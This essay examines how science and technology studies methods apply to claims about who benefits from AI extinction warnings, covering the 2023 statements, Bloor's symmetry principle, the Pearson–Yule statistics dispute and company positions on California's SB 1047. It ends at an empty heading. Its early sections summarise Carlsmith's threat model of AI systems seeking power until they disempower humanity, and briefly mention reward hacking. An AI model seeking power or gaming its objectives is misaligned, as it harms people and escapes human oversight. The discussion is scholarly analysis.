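# Analysing who benefits from AI extinction warnings: methods from science and technology studies and their limits

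## What the critics are analysing, and three questions to keep apart

An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans or permanently take away their control over their own future. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued this for years in books and technical papers, and in 2023 hundreds of scientists and company heads publicly endorsed the claim. Some critics replied that AI poses no such danger, and some, often the same people, asked who benefits when the public hears the warning.

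Interest-based analysis means explaining why people make, believe or spread a claim by what they stand to gain from it. Careful methods for doing this come mostly from science and technology studies (STS) and related fields. STS is the social and historical study of how people make, accept and use scientific knowledge and technologies. A rebuttal is an argument that a claim is false, or that a premise of the argument for it is false or unsupported.

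### The statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, but the letter does not use the word "extinction". More than 31,000 people have signed it. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses human thinking, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for it. More than 134,000 people have signed that call.

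The better-known warning is much shorter. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Californian nonprofit released on 30 May 2023, is one sentence of 22 words. It ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as something that should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the notable signatories, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Leaders of Meta had not signed. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories kept the text this short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The statement therefore contains no premises for a critic to rebut. It is easier to ask why these people signed,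 and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked at once, in a headline, whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

In late June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise its two complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which is relevant in a dispute about interests.) Both complaints are about the effects of such talk, but the editors' closing lines also contrast "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "actual risks", which amounts to a verdict on whether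 the danger is real.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected to this. They granted that the field's leading scientists disagree, but argued that *Nature*'s editors could not have the expertise to settle the matter, let alone so confidently. Both were affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Price as a former academic director and Connelly as its director at the time. A blogger with no such post reacted the same way, complaining in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that the editors dismissed the concern "without engagement".

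### The argument a rebuttal would have to meet

The premises missing from the 22-word statement are in longer works, and the usual reference is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the pause letter's signatories also cite. Carlsmith, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave six premises about the period up to 2070. Merging his first two leaves five:

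1. People will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans with a realistic grasp of what power would do for them. There will be strong incentives to build them.
2. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but look attractive enough to deploy.
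3. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended and very damaging ways, because of problems with their objectives.
4. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
5. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of the separate probabilities. Carlsmith estimated it at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later. He also warned that this is only one version of the worry. Swoboda and colleagues set out a version that includes an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. Carlsmith puts less weight on that idea. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a separate route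 to extinction, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and this doesn't require a power-seeking machine. Because these versions rely on different premises, rebutting one may not rebut another.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is an example of a rebuttal. It challenges the support for the second and third premises. Defenders of the argument usually appeal to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it regardless of the consequences. He writes that money would serve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument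 needs agents that care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in order to gain power. He contends that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish that there will be such agents.

Defenders may have good answers, but these would have to be about agents and goals, since Thorstad's reasoning doesn't depend on who paid for Carlsmith's report or who profits if the public believes it. Thorstad has also written criticism about who benefits. Swoboda and colleagues recount a 2024 blog post in which he argued that technology companies use talk of existential risk to look safety-minded and to deflect attention from harm they already cause.

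### Two research communities and the people who study them

AI safety is the research community that formed around concerns about accidents and loss of control of advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about superintelligence, which later researchers turned into engineering problems. One is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the job its designers intended. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, has heavily influenced the field. Many of the field's critics object most to longtermism, the view that the far future should be a central moral concern.

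The AI ethics community grew up around present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Its researchers draw on critical theory, applied ethics and STS to study the fairness, accountability and transparency of systems already in use. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the objective represented. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 between the two communities, and found that 83 percent of co-author links stayed within one community. Keywords are a crude way to sort people, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, so the split is probably less clean than that figure suggests. Still, several of the best-known critics of extinction warnings come from AI ethics, so they belong to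 one side of the rivalry they are analysing.

STS scholars instead ask how a claim or device won acceptance, including who backed it, through which institutions, and with what picture of the future. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is a typical application to AI. It studies sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared visions of the future that people expect science and technology to bring about. It compares three groups, including proponents of existential risk, on the future they want, their view of the present social order, the role they give to science and technology, and how much room they see for human action. The comparison does not cover whether the risk is real.

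### What the critics wrote

Public criticism of the warnings mostly developed outside this literature. The footnotes to the pause letter cite a 2021 paper on large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its authors were unhappy with the citation. In a reply published by the Distributed AI Research Institute on 31 March (DAIR (2023) in what follows), they described the race towards bigger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and tied the letter to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter advances a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, denied that the campaign was an attempt to slow OpenAI down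 and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the fullest argument from self-interest in an Undark op-ed on the 22-word statement. He gave two reasons why people who build and sell AI might want the public to worry about extinction. First, drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than repairing the bias, surveillance and job losses that AI already causes. Second, he wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful.

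Neither Calo nor the DAIR reply cites any work in STS, though one would hardly expect an op-ed to. Like STS scholars, both ask who is speaking and from what position, but neither gives a method by which a sceptical reader could check that the gain exists and that it explains anything. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) works within STS, drawing on its studies of hype and imagined futures to argue that promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, hold investors' attention because nobody can check them now.

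All of these critics also dispute the premises, usually in passing. Calo wrote that there was "no obvious path" from the models of 2023 to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. The DAIR reply called the letter's powerful digital minds "imaginary". Belsunces Gonçalves says in his abstract that AGI lacks technical feasibility, though in his introduction he calls its feasibility a matter of strong controversy. These are objections to the first premise on the list above, but they are thin as rebuttals. Each is a sentence or a phrase, while the critics spend pages on motive and effect.

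New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* is more careful. It points out that Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried kept themselves in the press by predicting an AI apocalypse, but allows that they might believe it. It then traces the worry to an internet forum whose members had spent years on little else, and adds, "That does not make them wrong."

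### Truth, origin and effect

An AI extinction warning raises three questions that call for different evidence: whether it is true, why people make and believe it, and what effects it has as it circulates. Judging whether it is true requires studying AI systems, the people who will build them, and the argument that connects those systems to catastrophe. Explaining why people make and believe it requires studying those people. Self-interest is only one possible explanation, along with honest conviction, training and the company they keep. The warning's effects can include changes in who gets funding, who gets a hearing, and which laws pass or fail.

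Benefit is easily mistaken for motive. Taken literally, Mitchell's remark that a narrative benefits the institute's supporters is about the narrative's effect. A claim about its origin would also need evidence that the supporters spread the narrative because it benefits them.

Calo answers all three questions in his op-ed. He thinks the risk is low. He thinks most of the signatories he knows are "genuinely concerned", but that market forces also played a part in the statement. And he expects a public fixation on extinction to help industry insiders and draw money and attention away from present harm (the distraction charge). He could be wrong about the risk and still be right about the rest, because warning of a real catastrophe may still benefit companies.

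Confusion starts when one remark addresses several questions at once. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, said of the 22-word statement in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*: "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." "Self-serving" is about origin, that the signatories acted for their own advantage. "Hype" can mean promotion, which is an effect, or exaggeration, which is a matter of truth. "Don't be fooled" is advice to withhold belief. Most readers will come away thinking that the danger is not real, but Baker's sentence only gives them a reason to distrust the people who announced it. An executive can sign for the publicity and still be right about the danger. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy.

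Defenders of the warnings make the same mistake. A reader replied to Calo in the comments, "Maybe they want you to believe it because they believe it." That may well be so, but it only offers another explanation of why people issue the warnings. It doesn't show that the warnings are correct, since sincere people have been wrong about the end of the world before.

Claims about the warnings' effects can also rest on an unstated judgement about whether the warnings are true. According to an article in Scientific American, corporate laboratories' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A researcher could read hearings and draft laws to check whether the reports draw regulators' attention. But the reports misdirect that attention only if the scenarios are imaginary, and to show that they are, the critic has to examine the premises behind them.

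## Explaining belief and disbelief by the same kinds of cause

Critics who ask why people believe an extinction warning usually don't ask why others disbelieve it. The philosopher David Bloor's rule against such selectiveness, proposed in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), is that a sociologist should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Much of STS grew out of the argument that followed.

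### Bloor's four tenets

Bloor worked at the Science Studies Unit of the University of Edinburgh and called his approach the strong programme. It has four tenets:

1. Causality: the sociologist looks for the conditions that bring a belief about. Some of these are social and some are not, and what people observe is among them.
2. Impartiality: true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, successes and failures all need explaining.
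3. Symmetry: the same types of cause should explain both sides of each of those pairs.
4. Reflexivity: the explanations must in principle apply to sociology too.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. Suppose a historian explains that astronomers accepted Copernicus because of his evidence and that churchmen resisted him because of their politics. Her account is impartial, since it explains both beliefs, but it isn't symmetrical, because it uses one type of cause for the belief that won and another for the belief that lost.

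Bloor argued against the view that only error needs a social explanation. On that view, when someone believes a truth on good grounds, the grounds explain the belief and a sociologist has nothing to add. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, for instance, wanted historians to reconstruct the rational growth of a science first, and then to use psychological and social factors to explain whatever the reconstruction could not.

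Older research on water fluoridation followed this pattern. *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) recounts how dozens of social scientists studied why people objected to fluoride in public water. Nearly all of them assumed that fluoridation was scientifically correct, so they explained the opposition by age, poor schooling, conservative politics, alienation or confusion. They almost never mentioned the scientific evidence opponents cited. They also saw no need to explain why health officials supported fluoridation, although the United States Public Health Service, a leading promoter, had itself invited one of the researchers to study the issue.

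A symmetrical study would examine both camps' claims with the same tools. The analyst sets aside whether the claims are true while explaining why people believe them, so the study wouldn't imply that the opponents were right or that the two cases were equally good. A social cause doesn't always discredit a belief, either. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* argues that because science is a collective activity, its rationality must have some institutional basis that sociologists can analyse. Peer review and laboratory training are social causes of belief, and people set them up partly to make beliefs more accurate.

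### Two ways to measure the same table

Critics of the strong programme doubted that it could explain anything as technical as mathematics. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who worked with Bloor, chose a mathematical case. His *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981) devotes a chapter to a quarrel between Karl Pearson, the leading British statistician of his day, and Pearson's former assistant, Udny Yule.

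They disagreed about tables with only four numbers. *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (Yule, 1912) begins with a smallpox epidemic in Sheffield in 1887–88. Of 4,151 vaccinated patients, 3,951 recovered and 200 died. Of 552 unvaccinated patients, 278 recovered and 274 died. Vaccination and recovery clearly go together, and the disagreement was over how to measure how closely.

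The obvious measure is the difference between the two recovery rates, which were 95 and 50 percent in Sheffield. In a milder epidemic in Leicester they were 99 and 88 percent. By this measure the association in Leicester was only a quarter as strong, but that is unfair to the vaccine: 88 percent of the unvaccinated recovered anyway, so the difference could never have been more than 12 points. Yule preferred a coefficient he called Q. Write *a* and *b* for the vaccinated who recovered and died, and *c* and *d* for the unvaccinated who recovered and died. Then

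Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Q is 0 when recovery is unrelated to vaccination, and 1 when no vaccinated patient dies or no unvaccinated patient survives. It is 0.90 for Sheffield and 0.86 for Leicester. Q stays the same if the authorities vaccinate more people and the recovery rates of the two groups don't change. Yule thought this important because the number of vaccinated people depends on how actively officials enforce the law.

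In 1900, Pearson had instead assumed that a continuous quantity lay behind each pair of classes. Recovery or death reflected a person's strength to resist smallpox, and the presence or absence of a scar reflected the degree of effective vaccination. He assumed that the two quantities together follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, or bell curve, and that each pair of classes comes from cutting one quantity at a threshold. His coefficient is the correlation between the two quantities that would produce the four numbers in the table. For Sheffield it is about 0.77.

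Yule thought it absurd to assume that a hidden quantity following a bell curve lay behind such data. People who have died of smallpox, he wrote, are "all equally dead", and nobody could tell from four numbers whether the assumption was true. He also tested it where he could. Pearson had published a coefficient of 0.55 for eye colour in fathers and sons, after dividing eight shades into lighter and darker. If his assumption had held, moving the dividing lines should barely have changed the coefficient, but Yule moved them and got values between 0.28 and 0.58 from the same families.

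Q has the opposite weakness. If two quantities do follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, Q is 0.60 when both are cut at their averages and 0.67 when both are cut one standard deviation higher, although nothing about the people has changed. Q is therefore poorly suited to comparing a table of eye colours with an ordinary correlation for height. Pearson and his colleague David Heron defended Pearson's approach at great length in 1913, and statisticians still use both his coefficient and Q.

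MacKenzie's explanation starts from this stalemate. Both men were competent, they knew each other's work, and neither the mathematics nor the data forced them to agree. But they used coefficients for different purposes. Yule worked on vaccination and poor relief, and wanted to summarise counts as they stood. Pearson needed coefficients on a single scale because he wanted to compare the inheritance of traits he could measure, such as height, with that of traits he could only sort into classes, such as eye colour or a teacher's rating of a child's ability.

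MacKenzie argues that Pearson wanted this comparison so much because of eugenics, the programme of improving a population by influencing who has children. If mental ability runs in families as strongly as height, a eugenicist can argue that better breeding will do more for a nation than better schools. MacKenzie writes that for Pearson, Francis Galton and R.A. Fisher, eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". He also argues that eugenics suited the professional middle class, to which Pearson belonged, because it ranked people by inherited ability rather than by land or money.

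The evidence gets weaker along this chain. The technical papers show the difference in aims. The evidence for the link to eugenics includes a 1912 lecture, quoted in the teaching slides *Statistics and eugenics*, in which Pearson said that showing Darwinism to apply to human problems had for years been the "raison d'etre" of his statistical work. Still, an interest in heredity might have been enough to motivate this work. The data in Pearson's *On the Theory of Contingency* include the coat colours of thoroughbred horses and pedigree dogs, which were not needed for a policy on human breeding. According to the historian Eileen Magnello, Pearson took charge of Galton's Eugenics Office at Galton's request. That was in 1906, six years after he had published the coefficient, although he had held eugenic views for longer. The link to class is the weakest, since Yule was a professional man too.

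The geneticist A.W.F. Edwards, who had studied under Fisher, was unimpressed by the whole approach. In *Hereditary Genius*, his review for the London Review of Books, he called it "an empty observation" that family background and early experience largely determine a person's intellectual motivation. That is a fair criticism of the link MacKenzie draws to class, but it misses his detailed explanation of why Pearson wanted a coefficient with one particular mathematical property.

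### The same questions for everyone in the AI dispute

In a symmetrical study of extinction warnings, a researcher would first list the groups that believe, doubt or dismiss them, then ask the same questions of each. The table below is a rough start, covering a few well-known people in 2023. Its entries are hypotheses to check, since a person's training, salary or values may not have influenced their beliefs.

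| | Extinction warners | Industry sceptics | AI ethics critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Joseph Carlsmith | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, who invests in AI start-ups | Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, co-authors of the DAIR reply |
| Training | Neural networks (Hinton); philosophy (Carlsmith) | Neural networks and machine learning | Computer science and linguistics |
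| Career | Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely; Altman runs OpenAI | LeCun built up Meta's AI research; Ng co-founded Google Brain and several companies | Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over a paper on language models |
| Funding | Company revenue and investors; donors close to effective altruism | Company revenue and investors | Universities and charitable foundations |
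| Values | Humanity's survival and long-term future | Open research and rapid progress | Justice for people whom AI already harms |
| Possible gain | Publicity for powerful products; grants for safety research | Fewer restrictions on what they build or fund | Attention and money for work on present harm |

Every column has an entry in the last row, so every group could gain from its position. The possibility of gain therefore can't by itself explain why warners hold their view while others reject it. An explanation has to identify a difference between the groups that affects what they believe.

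Comparing similar people helps with this. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but in 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement and LeCun ridiculed the fear behind it. Their shared technical training therefore can't explain the split. Working for an AI company doesn't explain it on its own either, since Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run AI companies and signed. An analyst could instead point to LeCun's employer, Meta, which was giving its models away and had the most to lose from rules against doing so. That might be right, but LeCun also had technical reasons. He held that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a dangerous system would need.

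Evidence can also cause belief or disbelief. Hinton has said that the newest language models performed well enough to make him think machines could overtake people much sooner than he had expected. He had the same training as before and still worked at Google when he changed his mind, so the new systems are a plausible cause. Under the symmetry principle, the analyst must then ask what LeCun made of the same systems, and can't explain Hinton's view by evidence but LeCun's by his salary.

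These comparisons look at different groups of people but the same AI, so they can't show whether a group would believe something else if AI were safer or more dangerous. Philosophers have had a related argument about the strong programme as a whole. Nick Tosh and Tim Lewens read the programme as explaining why people held one belief rather than another, and objected that it allows too narrow a range of alternatives. *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge* replies that they misunderstood the programme's purpose.

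In his op-ed, Ryan Calo explained the warning partly by what its signatories stood to gain, but gave an argument for his own doubt. An op-ed writer can choose whose motives to question. But a sociologist who explained the warners' belief by their interests and the doubters' disbelief by their reasons would break Bloor's rule, by assuming that the warners are wrong and then looking for what misled them. Defenders of the warnings break the rule just as badly when they say that Hinton followed the evidence while LeCun protected his employer.

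The symmetry principle requires the analyst to consider interests, evidence, training and values for every group. Accusing everyone of greed isn't enough, because it covers only interests. The analyst may still find that interests matter more for one group than for another.

### Does the analyst invent the interests?

The sociologist Steve Woolgar saw a problem with explaining beliefs by interests, even when an analyst attributes interests evenly. One of his examples in *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science* (1981) was MacKenzie's work on Pearson and Yule. An analyst can't observe an interest directly, so they infer it from letters, lectures and careers. They pick it from the many interests a person could have, usually already knowing what that person went on to do. Scientists also attribute interests to one another, often to attack each other in disputes. Woolgar wanted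 sociologists to study how people, including sociologists, construct interests and get them accepted as explanations.

The AI dispute lends some support to Woolgar's objection. Critics explained Altman's signature by a company's interest in making its product look powerful. One can explain the absence of Meta's leaders just as easily by a company's interest in avoiding regulation. An analyst who chooses the interest after seeing who signed can explain any list of signatures by self-interest. In the dispute over whom the pause letter served, an analyst following Woolgar would study how Mitchell made an interest seem present and how Max Tegmark made it seem absent, without deciding which of them was right.

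Barry Barnes, another member of the Edinburgh unit, and MacKenzie replied in the same journal later that year. Barnes distinguished the "hows" of cultural change from its "whys", arguing that a description of how people put their accounts together doesn't explain why a group adopted one account and dropped another. He argued that what people already know never completely determines how they will deal with the next case, and that their goals help explain what they do. He considered an attributed interest a hypothesis that further evidence can count for or against. MacKenzie denied that he had treated interests as plain facts, and defended his attributions of interests as the kind of fallible inference from documents that historians make all the time. In *Critique and criticism*, a rejoinder printed directly after their replies, Woolgar shifted the argument to the proper reading of ethnomethodology,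 the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they and others do.

In an afterword to the second edition of his book, Bloor responded to critics who had argued that people must interpret their interests before acting on them, and that explaining those interpretations would require further interests, and so on without end. He answered that an interest can shape how someone thinks without the person ever reflecting on it.

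Barnes seems to have the stronger argument, provided that the analyst says what would count against the hypothesis. MacKenzie's explanation, for example, would have failed if Pearson had been indifferent to comparisons between mental and physical inheritance, or if Yule had been just as keen on them. For AI, the analyst would need to write down what each company stands to gain or lose from warning the public before looking up which ones did. If companies kept warning when it lost them customers or brought them expensive rules, that would count against the hypothesis that they warn for gain.

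### Whom a symmetrical analysis helps

A symmetrical analysis may be fair and still affect the two sides unequally. In *Captives of Controversy*, Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin compare what happened when each of them tried to study a public controversy without taking sides. Scott studied a plan to bring live foot-and-mouth virus into an Australian laboratory, Martin studied fluoridation, and Richards studied the claim by the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that large doses of vitamin C help against cancer. In each case, the side with less scientific standing welcomed the research and the established side resented it.

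The three had expected something else. Martin interviewed 11 leading supporters of fluoridation in Australia and 6 leading opponents, and sent all of them a draft. Five opponents commented. Only two supporters replied, one to say he wanted nothing to do with the article and the other to ask Martin to leave out his name. Richards sent a paper to Charles Moertel, a cancer specialist at the Mayo Clinic who had tested vitamin C and found no benefit. He admired her analysis of the case for vitamin C, but told her that her analysis of orthodox cancer research, which used the same approach, was a diatribe.

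Scott and colleagues conclude that a symmetrical analysis almost always helps the side with less scientific credibility. Existing accounts treat the established view as knowledge and the rival view as a mistake to be explained, so an author who treats them alike raises the standing of the rival view and lowers that of the established one, whatever she intends. Scott and colleagues also call neutral social analysis a myth. Three cases, each told by the researcher who lived through it, are a small basis for "almost always", but the sociologist Harry Collins, whose own study of parapsychology had met the same reception, accepted nearly all of their description.

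Collins (1991), in *Captives and victims*, rejected the conclusion by separating how a researcher works from what the work does in the world. A physicist may give up weapons research because she fears its consequences, although those consequences never affected how she took her measurements. In the same way, a sociologist can use a neutral method and accept that one side will benefit. Collins admitted that he worried about charlatans using such research, and Bruno Latour, another leading figure in STS, later had similar worries about climate change deniers. But Collins pointed out that a researcher can answer a charge of biased method with evidence, whereas nobody can control how other people use a finished study.

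Martin, Richards and Scott replied that the separation breaks down earlier than Collins supposed. If a researcher knows that symmetrical analysis usually helps the weaker side, then choosing it is already a partisan act. The method also affects what evidence the researcher gets to see. Pauling and Cameron had let Richards spend months going through their files, while the director of the National Cancer Institute was too busy to meet her.

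The access Pauling and Cameron gave her exposed their private motives but not their opponents', so readers might suppose that only the vitamin C side had any. Something similar could happen with AI. Many safety researchers and effective altruists argue at length on public forums, and Open Philanthropy published a list of its grants, whereas companies keep most of their deliberations private. An analyst who relies on documents will therefore have more to say about these researchers, effective altruists and funders than about the companies.

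It is harder to predict which side a symmetrical study of AI warnings would help, because each side's standing depends on the audience. It will raise the warners' standing with readers who regard extinction as science fiction, and the critics' standing with readers who consider the danger settled science.

Under the reflexivity tenet, the same questions apply to the sociologists. In an interview with Briatte (2007), Bloor recalled that David Edge, the former radio astronomer who made the appointments at the Edinburgh unit, probably picked people who shared his scientific outlook, and that this led to a sociology concerned with causes. MacKenzie first met members of the unit at meetings of the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science. In an oral history interview, Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), he said he went to the meetings "Because I was a radical". One could explain his account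 of Pearson by his radicalism, much as he explained Pearson's coefficient by eugenics, but his account might still be accurate, as Pearson's algebra was.

Scholars seldom volunteer such information. Martin (1998), in *Captivity and Commitment*, observes that most science studies scholars he has met are highly committed to causes, methods, styles of writing and their own careers, but that formally acknowledging this is unpopular despite all the talk of reflexivity. In a study of AI warnings, the table above would need a fourth column for the analysts. STS scholars want a say in how governments handle AI, and their case for this gets stronger whenever they find that interests have shaped a technical claim.

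## Finding out who benefits from a warning

Someone can gain from a warning without issuing it for that reason. Dentists earn money from patients who worry about their teeth, but most of them would advise against sugar even if it earned them nothing. To show that AI companies warn of extinction because it pays, an analyst has to do four things:

1. Name the benefit precisely enough to check it. "Fear is good for business" is too vague, whereas "more customers sign contracts in the months after a warning" could turn out to be false.
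2. Show that the benefit arrives, and that the warning brought it about.
3. Show that the speaker could foresee the benefit. Internal documents are the best evidence, as they were for the tobacco companies.
4. Rule out that the speaker would have issued the warning anyway. It helps to look at what they said before they could gain, whether they keep saying it when it costs them, and what similar people with nothing to gain say.

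A company's conduct helps with the last step only if a company that warns for gain would act differently from one that warns out of conviction. One can write this as a ratio of probabilities:

P(conduct, if the company warns for gain) / P(conduct, if it warns from conviction).

An analyst can divide the probability of some conduct if a warning is made for gain by its probability if the warning is made from conviction. A ratio well above 1 favours gain, a ratio well below 1 favours conviction, and a ratio near 1 fits both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of executives who warn for gain would sign a one-sentence statement, and 80 percent of those who warn from conviction would. The ratio is 0.75, so a signature is very weak evidence. If 10 percent of the first group would give up a profitable product, against 50 percent of the second, the ratio is 0.2, and giving one up would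 be much stronger evidence of conviction. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but estimating them makes the analyst consider how a sincere company would behave too.

Many people have both motives. Self-interest may then explain when and to whom an executive talks about the danger, even if it doesn't explain why he believes in it.

### What critics think the companies gain

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected critics' claims about how technology companies benefit from warnings. Critics say the warnings make the companies' products look powerful, attract investment and recruits, give executives influence over policy, and encourage red tape that only large companies can afford. Bristow and colleagues also list the distraction charge, and add that media companies gain because alarming stories hold readers' attention. They present these benefits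 as facts and don't measure them. The table lists what one could look for.

| Alleged benefit | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An image of power | Customers rate a company's models more highly after it warns, without new test results | Customers follow test results and prices, or the warnings put them off |
| Investment | Investors give the danger as a reason to buy; companies that warn raise more than similar ones that don't | Companies play down the danger to investors; dismissive companies raise as much |
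| Recruits | New staff say the warnings drew them | Staff resign over the danger or campaign against their employer |
| Influence over rules | Officials consult a company because it warned, and adopt its proposals | The warnings bring rules the company opposed, or official hostility |
| Barriers to rivals | The company backs rules that burden rivals more than itself | The company fights binding rules, or backs rules that spare its rivals |

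### SB 1047 and the moat that nobody wanted

The charge about barriers to rivals is the easiest to test, because companies have to take positions on bills. Fortune (2024) recalled that many people were suspicious when Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation in May 2023. They feared regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The first serious test was California's SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to reduce the risk that such a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and barred them from releasing it if an unreasonable risk remained. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both invest in start-ups, portrayed the bill as a ploy by market leaders to use regulation to keep out competitors.

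If they were right, the market leaders should have welcomed the bill. But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no Big Tech company publicly supported it. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. Membership is weak evidence, since a company may disagree with its trade group. Both investors also owned stakes in OpenAI, so they would have shared in any advantage the moat gave it.

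The investors had interests of their own. NVCA, the American venture capital association, objected in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill could stifle innovation, writing on behalf of investors and the entrepreneurs they support. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, that it would hinder investment.

On 21 August 2024 two companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement wrote letters about the bill. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that national security and competition with China require federal rules. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, but it did not object to what the protocols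 would require.

OpenAI's opposition counts against the idea that Altman warned of extinction to get regulation that would protect his company from competitors, or at least this regulation, but it doesn't show that he was sincere. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, objected that Altman had publicly supported regulation before his company fought it, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's preference for a federal law makes sense whether or not he was sincere. One national law would be simpler to obey and enforce, but Congress had by then mostly given up on passing one before the election, so waiting for it also meant no binding rules.

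In the other, more favourable letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The company had earlier asked for amendments and got many of them. Legislators dropped a planned new regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurs. A company protecting itself would want such changes, but so might one worried about rigid rules in a young field.

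Anthropic noted that the bill would largely exempt smaller developers, so the company can hardly have supported it to keep start-ups out. It could have hoped to burden its large rivals, since it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required and complained that some companies still had none. But a company that sincerely believed its warnings would also want its rivals to have such a policy.

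A week before Anthropic's letter, The Nation (2024) called the industry's resistance "a real mask-off moment". Company leaders had said that extinction was possible and regulation necessary, but then none of the major companies supported the bill. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. A critic who treats both support for regulation and opposition to it as proof of self-interest has an explanation that no conduct could refute.

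In September, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had endorsed the bill. Those who still worked at a company that opposed it risked annoying their employer. They also stood to gain modestly, since the bill would have protected whistleblowers. Newsom vetoed it later that month.

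The two companies continued to disagree about regulation in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter California law that makes large developers publish their safety policies, while OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

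### Two political networks

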